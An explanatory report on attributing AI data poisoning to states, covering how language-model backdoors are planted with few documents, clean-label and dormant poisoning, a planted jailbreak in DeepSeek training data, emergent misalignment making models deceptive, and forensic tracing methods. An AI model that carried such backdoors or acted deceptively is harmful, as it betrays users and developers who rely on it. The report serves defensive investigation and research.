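# Attributing data poisoning to a state: evidence, deniability and deterrence

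## What data poisoning is, and what it takes to blame a state for it

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data that an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns from, or looks things up in, so that the system misbehaves. Attributing an attack means assigning responsibility for it to a person, a group or a state. Governments have attributed computer break-ins to one another since the late 1990s. Poisoning is harder to attribute, mostly because an attacker can do it without breaking into anything.

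Machine-learning researchers also use the phrase "training data attribution", but they mean working out which training examples caused a model's behaviour. The plainer name for this is data tracing.

### How a model learns, and how it learns the wrong thing

Take a program that sorts photographs of military vehicles into tanks and trucks. Its developers start with a corpus, the whole body of examples on which they train the model: say, a hundred thousand photographs, each with a label that some person attached. The model itself is a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, software feeds in a photograph, compares the model's answer with the label, scores the error, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It does this millions of times. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average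 error

(1/N) · Σ ℓ( f_θ(x_i), y_i )

where N is the number of photographs, x_i is one of them, y_i is its label, f_θ(x_i) is the model's answer and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer.

The model learns what counts as a tank only from the labels, not from that formula, so anyone who controls some of the labels has some control over the result. Because every photograph adjusts the same parameters, the finished model contains no record of what each one changed.

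Now suppose an adversary adds a few hundred photographs to the corpus, each showing a tank with a small yellow triangle on the hull and labelled "truck". Training reduces the model's error on these pictures by teaching it that the triangle means "truck". A large model can learn this rule along with everything else, so it still labels ordinary tanks correctly, and the developers' tests, which contain no triangles, show nothing wrong. But when a tank with a triangle appears, the model labels it a truck. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, gives a similar example with stickers on drones and puts the typical loss of accuracy on clean test data at under 1%.

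Other poisoning has no trigger. An attacker may want the model to get worse at everything, or to fail all the time on one narrow subject. Hershkovitz imagines a tool for spotting online radicalisation that works well in general but keeps flagging one minority's posts as high-risk. Poisoning can also be subtler than the wrong labels in the tank example. In "clean-label" poisoning, every label is correct but the attacker has altered the pictures or text very slightly, so a human checker finds nothing wrong.

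Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn in much the same way, except that the next word of the text serves as the label. Developers train them first on a huge amount of text scraped from the internet, then on smaller sets of model answers, and then on people's ratings of their output. An attacker may need to poison only a tiny share of this data. Hershkovitz reports experiments by the AI company Anthropic and others in which 250 documents, about 0.00016% of the training text, were enough to put a backdoor into a model with 13 billion parameters.

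### Where bad data gets in

The entry points in Hershkovitz's survey are mostly the ordinary routes by which developers get their data.

- The public web. Developers scrape pages, forums and Wikipedia in bulk, and nobody reads most of what comes in. A false edit that Wikipedia's volunteers soon reverse can survive in a saved copy of the site and go on feeding training runs for months or years.
- Shared datasets and models. Few developers build everything themselves. They download image collections, buy from data brokers, and start from models that strangers have posted, occasionally under a name chosen to resemble a well-known one.
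- Labelling contractors. Companies pay large pools of casual workers to attach labels. On one marketplace for such work, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, researchers found that 25% to 35% of responses looked suspicious or unreliable. Most of that is presumably carelessness, which gives a malicious worker something to hide behind.
- Insiders. An employee or contractor with access to the training data can change it directly, out of a grievance or because a foreign service recruited them.
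- User feedback. Ratings and live conversations can steer a model too. Microsoft's chatbot Tay went wrong in 2016 because of what its users fed it.
- Retrieval databases. Many systems fetch documents at the moment someone asks a question and build the answer from them. The model can be perfectly clean and still repeat a corrupted document.

Hershkovitz's survey formally defines poisoning as covering only training, but later includes retrieval. The broader definition is more useful to an investigator because a planted web page can mislead a chatbot that retrieves it today and then end up in the training data for next year's model.

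How hard attribution is depends a good deal on how the poisoned data got in. A recruited insider is an espionage case, which counter-intelligence officers know how to investigate. A hacked data server leaves the same kinds of traces as any other hacked server. Attribution becomes harder when the attacker merely published the material and the victim collected it.

### Why a state would bother

*The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that the spread of AI analysis creates an opening for data corruption as a military strategy. The US military uses a system called Maven for many tasks, including targeting decisions in the Iran conflict. Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own decision support systems for purposes ranging from logistics to cyber operations, and Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases.

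A decision support system processes large volumes of data and produces recommendations for commanders. The memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the think tank IAPS, lists misidentified targets, more collateral damage and unintended escalation as possible results of a failure. Having a human formally in control does not remove the risk, because that person works from the system's recommendations.

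*From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College publication, points out that operators can in principle check a classifier that identifies enemy vehicles, and retrain it if it proves faulty. Generative systems that help with intelligence analysis and planning are harder to check. Trust in tools that describe the current state of affairs can rest partly on the quality of the data and on its provenance, the record of where each piece of data came from, who handled it and when. Poisoning attacks this basis for trust. It may not need to succeed to do harm, because an army that only suspects its data has to choose between using a tool it doubts and switching it off.

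### How investigators attribute an ordinary intrusion

The technical literature on AI attacks offers limited help in identifying the attacker. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks by type of system, stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, but not by the attacker's identity. Two decades of experience with hacking are a better guide to that question.

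*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) gives the standard account. Investigators begin with what the intruder left on the victim's machines. Malicious code is often the best evidence, because intruders reuse their tools. Analysts concluded that the same people wrote Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and a spying tool called Duqu, because the two shared key modules and the code was not widely available. Intruders also reuse servers, and a company that rents out a server may hold registration details and logs.

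Attackers' working hours and language can help identify them. When the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers in May 2014, its evidence included the hours they worked. Their malware checked for instructions during Shanghai business hours, and they switched that function off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. In an espionage tool named Careto, the Russian security firm Kaspersky found Spanish slang and Spanish-language computer settings. Rid and Buchanan warn that working hours and language are both easy to fake, so investigators use them mainly to support a case that already rests on other evidence.

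Mistakes are harder to fake. A researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike used registration data to trace an intruder's handle, "cpyy", to a real name and then to an online photo album. One folder, labelled "office", held pictures of military hats and of a building in Shanghai, which the researcher matched to the headquarters of a Chinese army signals unit. Rid and Buchanan find this evidence convincing but report that other leading firms are more sceptical of research into online personas.

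The difficulty of an operation is also evidence of who was behind it. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of one Iranian plant and, almost certainly, centrifuges of the same model to test on. Few governments could have managed this, and probably no one outside a government could have.

The strongest attributions also draw on secret intelligence. Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into the US Defense Department, NASA and other bodies, came to light in 1998 and at first overwhelmed the FBI. Defense Department analysts then combined the forensic traces with intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead photographs of suspect buildings, which they checked for recently installed communications equipment. They could attribute the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty only because they had these additional sources. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only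 states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty.

They also describe how uncertainty grows as an inquiry moves from technical questions to political ones. Questions about how the intruder got in have concrete answers, while questions about who gave the order, and why, depend more on assumption and judgement. How far a government takes the inquiry depends on the stakes, which is what they mean by "attribution is what states make of it".

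### What goes missing when the attacker only publishes

Suppose that, without any break-in, someone put text on the web, a developer's crawler (the program that collects pages automatically) picked it up, and a model trained on it now behaves oddly. Here is how useful the investigator's usual clues are in this case.

| Clue | In an intrusion | When the attacker only published text |
|---|---|---|
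| Way in | A phishing email or a software flaw | None: the victim fetched the page |
| Malware | Code that analysts can match to earlier operations | None: the harmful material is prose |
| Servers | Machines that control the malware, often reused | Web hosts, domain registrations and user accounts |
| Working hours | Times of log-ins and commands | Posting times, easy to schedule |
| Language | Computer settings, file names, slang | The wording of the text, easy to translate or generate |
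| Target | The files the intruder searched for | Unclear: any developer might collect the page |
| Difficulty | Sometimes rules out all but a few states | Rules out very few people |
| Secret intelligence | Intercepts, informants | The same, if an agency was already watching |

The most serious loss is in the top row. An unauthorised program on a military network proves that someone hostile was there, even before anyone knows who wrote it. Millions of people lawfully publish web pages every day, and many of those pages contain falsehoods, so a false page doesn't prove the same thing. How the attacker got in, the concrete question at the easy end of Rid and Buchanan's gradient, therefore no longer has a concrete answer, and the uncertainty begins there.

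The row on difficulty matters almost as much. If 250 documents can be enough to poison a model, then a ministry, a criminal gang and a graduate student are all plausible suspects. Capability therefore hardly narrows the list of suspects, although it helped greatly with Stuxnet.

Timing also makes attribution harder. Rid and Buchanan observe that visible damage usually determines how much money and effort go into an investigation, and that an intrusion with no obvious damage may not be investigated at all. A backdoor does no visible damage until it is triggered, and by then the pages may be gone and the hosting company may have deleted its logs. The way an operation shuts down can also be a clue. Careto's operators, for example, took their network down within an hour of Kaspersky's report. A poisoner whose text is already in someone else's model has much less to shut down, so investigators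 have less to watch after exposure.

Investigators may find copies of poisoned text in web archives, because other people can collect whatever a crawler can, and Wikipedia keeps a public history of its edits. According to Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, states have become better at attributing intrusions and have attributed much of the significant activity, though many people once thought such attribution almost impossible. But that progress drew on years of published cases, which let analysts compare one operation's code and servers with another's. Poisoning has no comparable record yet. Of the four representative cases in Hershkovitz's study, two were research demonstrations and one was Tay. The only one with a link to a state is the Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian websites.

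### The four findings

To say that a government poisoned a model is to assert four things at once:

1. Somebody corrupted the model on purpose.
2. These particular data caused the misbehaviour.
3. This operator placed the data, the operator being the person or organisation that actually did it.
4. The operator was acting for this state.

Each of these can be wrong even if the others are right. The odd behaviour may be a defect, or it may accurately reflect a biased internet. The suspicious pages may be real propaganda that had no effect on this model. The account that posted them may belong to someone who copied them from elsewhere. The operator may be an enthusiast or a proxy, which is a contractor, company, criminal group or volunteer that acts for a state without being part of it. International law has its own test for when a proxy's conduct counts as the state's.

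In an intrusion, the malware is usually enough to establish hostile purpose and cause, so most of the argument is about the culprit and the sponsor. In a poisoning case, investigators have to establish all four, and doubt about each one lowers confidence in the whole accusation. If an investigator is 80% sure of each finding, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that the whole accusation is right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. To be 90% sure of the whole accusation, the investigator needs to be about 97% sure of each finding.

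That arithmetic applies to an investigator who starts with the model and works outwards. An investigation can also start with evidence about the attacker. Rid and Buchanan note that, with intrusions, intelligence sometimes comes before any technical sign. An intercepted order to seed false documents would be strong evidence of purpose, operator and state together, but it would not show that the documents ever reached the model or changed it. If the attempt failed and the model had an unrelated defect, the two together could look just like a successful attack.

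### Plausible deniability

States have long preferred operations that they can disown. On 18 June 1948 the US National Security Council issued directive NSC 10/2, which put the Central Intelligence Agency in charge of covert operations. Its definition of these operations, quoted in the State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*, requires that American responsibility not be evident to outsiders and that, if an operation comes to light anyway, Washington can still "plausibly disclaim any responsibility". The second requirement, which applies when secrecy fails, is plausible deniability, a state's ability to deny its part in an act without anyone being able to disprove the denial conclusively.

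In the mid-1970s a US Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, found that officials had stretched plausible deniability, a doctrine meant to protect the country, to hide the decisions of presidents and their senior staff. The officials kept orders vague and rarely wrote them down. An investigator trying to connect an operator to a government may therefore be looking for a document that never existed.

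In most of the operations covered by the 1948 directive, which included propaganda, economic warfare and sabotage, a government could deny that it was the sponsor but could hardly deny the event itself, such as a bridge blowing up. With data poisoning, it can also dispute that there was an attack. A government whose contractors filled the web with false reports can admit that they work for it, say that they were running a news service, and reply that foreign companies are responsible for what they choose to copy into their models.

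## Showing that a model was poisoned and that it was deliberate

A poisoning inquiry will usually start when someone notices a model behaving strangely. For example, a programmer might find that a coding assistant keeps introducing the same security flaw, or an analyst might notice that a model's summaries are always lenient toward one country. Models often behave strangely, and usually nobody intended it, so the first step is to rule out accidental causes.

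### Innocent causes

Bad data is the most mundane innocent explanation. Many labels come from careless casual workers, so a few hundred tanks labelled "truck" could be the work of one tired contractor. If that contractor's images all came from the same muddy training ground, the model may learn to associate mud with the label "truck", which would act much like a backdoor even though nobody planted it.

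The training process can go wrong too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, kept putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. The habit grew with each generation, whereas most bugs cause a sudden drop in some test score, which points to a particular change. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the cause was the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which the reward signal (the score that determines which answers training reinforces) accidentally favoured creature metaphors. The Nerdy setting produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other settings.

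If the word had been a politician's name instead of "goblin", plenty of people would have suspected a foreign government. Nobody outside OpenAI could have checked, because only OpenAI had the reward signal.

A stranger innocent cause is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. It happens during fine-tuning, a further round of training on a small specialised dataset. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduces the original finding. When researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, it gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. Bad advice in other fields had the same effect, and subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. In another replication, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*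 (2026), insecure code raised GPT-4o's score on a deception test by 23.1 percentage points. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

A company could damage its own model in this way by buying a cheap set of code examples. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the damage as broad but uneven across test questions. A model might therefore answer nine questions sensibly and the tenth appallingly, which would look suspicious because it would behave in much the same way if the tenth contained a trigger.

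Investigators can at least test this explanation by going back to the model as it was before fine-tuning, repeating the fine-tuning with and without the suspect dataset, and seeing whether the bad behaviour comes back. They need to use the same model because a dataset's effect can vary between models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites earlier work in which insecure code produced no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized Chinese model.

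### What 250 documents can do

The claim that 250 documents are enough to poison a language model comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They normally used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter, so bigger models were trained on more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each setup three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

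The researchers planted a harmless behaviour, in which the model should produce gibberish when the trigger phrase appears and write normally otherwise. They chose it partly because they could measure it during the first stage of training using perplexity, a standard measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 means that the text has noticeably degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by over 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough to plant the behaviour.

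Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker needs to control some percentage of the corpus. That would make big models safer, because the attacker would have to supply more text to poison a larger corpus. Souly and colleagues found that the percentage hardly mattered. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one and was no harder to poison. For that model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens.

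The pattern held in smaller experiments. In one, poisoned data made a partly trained model switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. In another, researchers fine-tuned finished chatbots to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples still determined how well the attack worked when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

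None of this shows that 250 web pages can make a commercial chatbot misjudge one country's troop movements. Producing gibberish is about the crudest behaviour an attacker could plant, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complicated behaviours need more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, so, as they point out, they have not demonstrated a complete attack. The largest commercial models are also far bigger than 13 billion parameters. An accuser who cites the 250 figure as proof that a subtle bias was easy to plant is claiming much more than the experiment showed.

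The result also helps an accused state argue that the behaviour arose by accident. If a few hundred documents are enough to plant a behaviour deliberately, a similar number could presumably produce one unintentionally. The web has many small, odd clusters of text, such as a broken template repeated across an online shop or the private slang of a gaming forum.

### Searching the corpus

Suppose that the poison is in there somewhere. Could an investigator find it by reading a random sample?

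Take a corpus of a billion documents, of which 250 are poisoned. The chance that a random sample of n documents contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−250n/1,000,000,000)

For a sample of a million documents, the exponent is −0.25, and the chance of finding at least one poisoned document is about 22%. Raising that chance to 50% takes a sample of about 2.8 million. One poisoned document proves very little, because the web contains many strange pages. At least two with the same peculiarity are needed to suggest a pattern. The last column of the table assumes that people read the documents, spending one minute on each and working 2,000 hours a year.

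| Documents sampled | Chance of at least one poisoned document | Chance of at least two | Working years to read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 22% | 3% | 8 |
| 2.8 million | 50% | 16% | 23 |
| 6.7 million | 81% | 50% | 56 |
| 12 million | 95% | 80% | 100 |

These figures are optimistic because they hold only if readers recognise every poisoned document on sight. If readers spot only half, they need to read twice as much for the same chance of finding one.

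Software can read all billion documents, but false alarms become the problem. A filter that wrongly flags one innocent document in a thousand will flag about a million of them. Even if it also catches all 250 poisoned documents, only about one flagged document in 4,000 will be poisoned.

An investigator who knows the trigger and has the complete corpus can use an ordinary text search to find every document that contains the trigger. Failing that, they can use statistical methods for data tracing. An investigator who can use neither approach has to read documents at random, and on these numbers, finding no poisoned documents in a random sample of a million is almost no evidence that the corpus is clean.

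### Poison that looks like ordinary data

Some poisoned data would get past a human reviewer even with unlimited time. In clean-label poisoning, the labels are correct, so a reviewer checking whether an image labeled "truck" shows a truck will find that it does. Hershkovitz reports that screening software also has trouble when attackers design their samples to look valid.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a batch of poisoned examples that had little or no effect on a model trained on that batch alone, but created a backdoor once the researchers added clean examples of a similar kind. In one harmless test, the training data consisted entirely of lists of numbers and contained no German. A model trained only on the poisoned lists still answered in English, but one trained on the poisoned and clean lists together answered in German whenever a certain name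 came up.

Clarke and colleagues propose that a model learns to link the odd behaviour to the trigger by contrasting examples with and without it. If every example the model sees contains both the task and the trigger, nothing in the data separates the two, and training tends to link the behaviour to the task. Clean examples of the same task, without the trigger, show that the task alone doesn't call for the behaviour, so the model links it to the trigger instead.

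The obvious way to test a suspicious batch of data is to train a small model on it, but that test could miss the poisoning. Investigators would need to test the batch together with the rest of the data the developer used, including data from suppliers who did nothing wrong. Clarke and colleagues studied fine-tuning and a small image classifier, so it is an open question how far their findings apply to the first, web-scale stage of training.

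### Behaviour that waits

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that large networks have enough spare capacity to memorise poisoned examples without getting noticeably worse at anything else. A backdoor can therefore pass the developer's tests and then do nothing for a long time. Hershkovitz calls this dormant poisoning and worries about manipulations that stay inactive until a crisis. A government that discovers one during a crisis will have little time to investigate and will be strongly tempted to blame whoever it is already quarrelling with.

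Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine a scenario set in late 2028 in which Chinese intelligence officers get poisoned code into the training data of a leading coding assistant. The assistant writes slightly flawed programs, but only for American customers, and rarely enough that the error rate looks normal. The company's researchers discover the problem nine months after release.

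Nine months is only part of the delay. The attackers had to post the code before the developer collected it, and the developer then had to train, test and release the model. By the time somebody notices the poisoning and asks a hosting company about the customer who uploaded the files, the upload and the company's logs of it could easily be two years old.

To show that certain data caused the behaviour, investigators also need the developer's records of the corpus as it stood when training began, the filter settings and, preferably, copies of the model saved during training. Banerjee and Aarne note that poisoned examples may leave "no obvious fingerprints in the final system", so an investigator who has the model but not the data may struggle to show what caused the behaviour. The faulty model is also evidence, and ordinary maintenance can damage it. When Souly and colleagues kept training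 models with a German-switching backdoor on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. A company that finds a suspected backdoor should therefore keep an untouched copy of the model before trying to fix it.

### Signs that somebody meant it

Intent is easiest to establish when the culprit confesses. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who planted text in public code repositories. The text later turned up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, where it let users get around the safety rules. Pliny co-wrote an article about it, so the motive is clear. Spies are unlikely to confess, and without a confession investigators have to rely on circumstantial evidence.

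Behaviour that appears only when particular words are present looks designed. The best real example is in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The firm gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks, added 121 variations of irrelevant details about the customer, and ran each combination five times. Serious security flaws appeared in 19% of the programs when no details were added, and in 27.2% when the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentions of the Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

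Anyone who tests 121 variations should expect about six to cross the usual 5% threshold of statistical significance by luck. But these are the words one would have guessed in advance, so luck is a weak explanation. The technology site VentureBeat understandably used the subheading "Provocative words turn code into a backdoor" in its article *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*.

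CrowdStrike found a repeatable, politically loaded trigger for insecure code in DeepSeek's model, but its researchers think it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write such code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the researchers suggest that training for this may have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things in general, with worse code as an accidental result. This may be a case of emergent misalignment. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an incident record, also calls the exact intent speculative.

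Even safety work can produce a trigger by accident. Some developers use inoculation prompting, in which they explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour during training so that the model learns to do it only when asked. In one of Clarke and colleagues' experiments, models trained this way on a mixture of data gave more misaligned answers than usual only when the request was present. An outsider who came across the request by chance would think it was a backdoor.

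A trigger's precision may help show that the poisoning was deliberate. Souly and colleagues made models that switched to German in response to an exact trigger and mostly ignored similar-looking phrases. DeepSeek-R1 reacted to a range of related subjects, as one would expect from a learned prejudice. A meaningless string that works only when every character is right would be hard to explain innocently, but a careful attacker could use an ordinary word as the trigger instead.

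**Coordinated timing.** If 300 similar pages appear in one week, from accounts created in the same month, somebody probably organised it, but the target may not have been an AI model. Hershkovitz points out that people were flooding the web with link farms, spam and coordinated forum posts to manipulate search engines and public opinion long before chatbots were trained on web text. Investigators have the same doubt about the Pravda network, whose pages could be meant for human readers, search engines or AI models. Bursts can also happen without an organiser, as when hundreds of sites publish the same news agency story within an hour.

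The fact that a government benefits from a model's bias is weak evidence that it poisoned the model. Nearly any bias on a political subject will suit some government, including one the model learned from unbalanced internet data without any tampering. The beneficiary may also be a company. Microsoft (2026) reports a growing trend of attacks that tamper with the memory of AI assistants for promotional purposes. Anyone trying to frame a government in a false-flag attack would also choose a bias that suits it.

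Three weak signs of poisoning may not add up to a strong case. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one strange behaviour in a hundred is due to poisoning. Suppose also that a sharp trigger is five times as common in poisoned models as in innocently faulty ones, a burst of similar pages three times as common, and an obvious beneficiary twice as common. If the signs are independent, they multiply the odds of poisoning by 5 × 3 × 2 = 30, from 1 to 99 up to 30 to 99. The probability of poisoning is then about 23%, which is high enough to justify further investigation but far too low to support an accusation.

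The signs may also not be independent. When a war breaks out, thousands of people post similar things about the same places in the same week, and most of the posts favour one side. The war alone would then explain the trigger, the timing and the beneficiary, so multiplying the probabilities of the three signs would badly overstate the case for deliberate poisoning.

### The suspicious curves

Cryptographers had a similar argument for more than two decades about numbers that many people suspected of hiding an American backdoor.

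Elliptic-curve cryptography protects digital signatures and web connections, and its users all rely on a few standard, public curves. The standards agency NIST published its set in 2000. Each curve comes from a seed, an arbitrary string of 20 bytes. A fixed procedure scrambles the seed and uses the result to set part of the curve's equation. The scrambling stops a designer from choosing a weak curve directly, but a designer who secretly knew about a class of weak curves could try seeds until one produced such a curve. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA) without explanation.

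The NSA had an obvious motive, and it had put a backdoor into a different standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). The innocent explanation for the seeds sounded like an excuse to anyone already suspicious. An NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had reportedly made them by scrambling a joke sentence about giving himself and a colleague a pay rise. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) reports that Solinas later tried to reconstruct the seeds to show that they were harmless, but found that he had forgotten the sentence.

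In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of the company's Claude model. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the employee left out the joke-sentence theory and that Claude found the answer in under half an hour. Somebody had started an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock and tried its outputs in order until they gave valid curves, so the seeds did not come from a sentence. For the most widely known curve, P-256, the clock was at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the seed was the 1,842nd the program tried.

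Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, rewrote the procedure independently to check it, then calculated how much freedom it left the NSA to cheat. If the agency could pick any of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years as the starting time, and then any of the first 16 suitable curves, it would have about a billion options, or 2³⁰. The best-known proposal for how it could have rigged the seeds needed 2⁷⁰, about a trillion times as many, which rules that proposal out. The program also seems to have skipped about half of the valid seeds. Nobody knows why, but Valsorda thinks it may just have been a bug.

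A suspected poisoning will rarely be settled so conclusively. The seeds had been public for 26 years, and anyone with a laptop can now rerun the procedure and check whether the output matches exactly. For AI models, however, most training corpora are secret, retraining a large model is extremely expensive, and the result is not a single number that can be compared.

Confirming the backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG took a different kind of evidence. Two Microsoft cryptographers showed in 2007 that whoever had chosen its constants could be holding a secret key to it. NIST replied that there was no evidence that anyone had the key. The mathematics could show that a backdoor was possible, but not that anyone intended one. In 2013, classified memos leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. *The strange story of "Extended Random"*, a cryptographer's account of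 a related puzzle, warns that with suspected backdoors "you never really get absolute proof", since some innocent explanation will always more or less fit. Both cases involved unexplained numbers from an agency that had every reason to want a way in, but the suspicion was right about the random number generator and, as far as anyone can now tell, wrong about the curves.

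## Tracing a model's behaviour back to the training data

Once investigators suspect that somebody poisoned a model, they need to find the data responsible. They can test suspect data by removing it, retraining the model and checking whether the odd behaviour disappears. Repeating this for every document in a large corpus would take too much computation, so researchers have developed ways to estimate what retraining would show. These work well on small image classifiers and on documents that a chatbot looks up, but they are much harder to apply to the text a large language model learns from.

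### Retraining without an example

The developers of the program that sorts tanks from trucks could measure how much one photograph contributed to the mistake about the yellow triangle. They would delete that photograph, train a new model on the other 99,999, and show it the same tank. If the new model is less confident in "truck", the photograph helped to cause the mistake. Testing every photograph this way takes 100,000 training runs. A language model's corpus might hold a billion documents, and a single training run can cost many millions of dollars.

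Even with unlimited money, this would be a poor test for poison. Training involves chance, such as the order of the data, so two models trained on the same corpus differ slightly, and those differences can hide the effect of one photograph. A bigger difficulty is that poisoned examples work as a group. If the model learned about the triangle from 300 photographs, it will still learn the same thing from the other 299, so removing any one of them reveals little. The developers would have to remove the right group, and the number of ways to choose 250 documents from a billion has more than 1,700 digits.

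### Influence functions

The best-known shortcut is the influence function, which Koh and Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, give it in essentially this form:

influence of z_i on z ≈ (1/N) · ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z_i)

- z is the behaviour under investigation, meaning an input together with the odd answer.
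- z_i is one training example, and N is the number of training examples.
- ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, as before. Here ℓ(z) treats the odd answer as the correct one, so it is low when the model is confident in that answer.
- ∇ℓ, the gradient, is a list with one number for each parameter, showing how fast the penalty rises as that parameter increases.
- H, the Hessian, is a table with a row and a column for each parameter. It describes how sharply the average penalty curves upwards as the parameters move away from their trained values. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push on the parameters into the distance they would move.
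- The small ᵀ means that the lists on either side are multiplied entry by entry and added up, which gives a single number.

That number estimates how much the penalty on the odd answer would change if z_i were not in the corpus. A positive number means the model would be less likely to give the odd answer without z_i, so z_i helped cause it.

A model with one parameter can illustrate the calculation. Suppose the model estimates the number of soldiers on a base, in hundreds, by multiplying the number of barracks by θ, and the penalty is half the squared error. It has two training examples. Example A is clean and lists one barracks and 100 soldiers. Example B is poisoned and lists two barracks and 600 soldiers, when the true figure is 200. The average penalty is lowest at θ = 2.6, so the trained model estimates that a base with one barracks has 260 soldiers. An investigator wants to know which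 example pushed that estimate up towards 300, so z is "one barracks, 300 soldiers".

∇ℓ(z) = (2.6 − 3) × 1 = −0.4

∇ℓ(A) = (2.6 − 1) × 1 = 1.6

∇ℓ(B) = (5.2 − 6) × 2 = −1.6

H = (1² + 2²) / 2 = 2.5

influence of A ≈ ½ × (−0.4) × (1/2.5) × 1.6 = −0.128

influence of B ≈ ½ × (−0.4) × (1/2.5) × (−1.6) = +0.128

The formula correctly identifies B as the source. Retraining a model this small is an easy way to check the answer. Without B, θ falls to 1 and the penalty on z rises from 0.08 to 2, an increase of 1.92, which is 15 times the estimate. The estimate was so far off because the formula assumes that removing an example is a tiny change, and B is half the corpus. Removing one document in a billion is a tiny change, but removing a few hundred that together create a backdoor may not be.

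Influence functions are harder to apply to real neural networks. For a model with 13 billion parameters, H would have about 1.7 × 10²⁰ entries, so software can only approximate it. The derivation also assumes that the average penalty has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which is generally untrue of neural networks. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) tested influence functions on a poisoned image classifier. Precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that were flagged) were both below 69%. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs, the calculation timed out after 15 days on four graphics processors.

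### Making the model forget

Shan and colleagues therefore test groups of examples. Their investigator starts with one wrong answer, the model and the complete training set, and doesn't need to know what kind of attack it was. The procedure goes like this:

1. For each training example, software estimates how the parameters would shift if the model had to forget it. Examples that taught the model similar things produce similar shifts.
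2. A clustering program splits the examples into two groups according to those shifts.
3. The investigator makes the model forget one group. A short extra round of training pushes the model to give every label equal probability on that group, while keeping its answers on everything else.
4. The investigator shows the altered model the input that went wrong. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the group was innocent and the investigator sets it aside.
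5. The investigator splits what is left and repeats the test until nothing more can be set aside.

In one experiment, the trigger was a yellow square. The original model assigned the wrong answer a probability of about 91%, calculated from the average penalties. Making the model forget a clean group of data raised this to about 98%, since there was less clean data to outweigh the poison. Making it forget the poisoned group cut the probability to about 0.1%.

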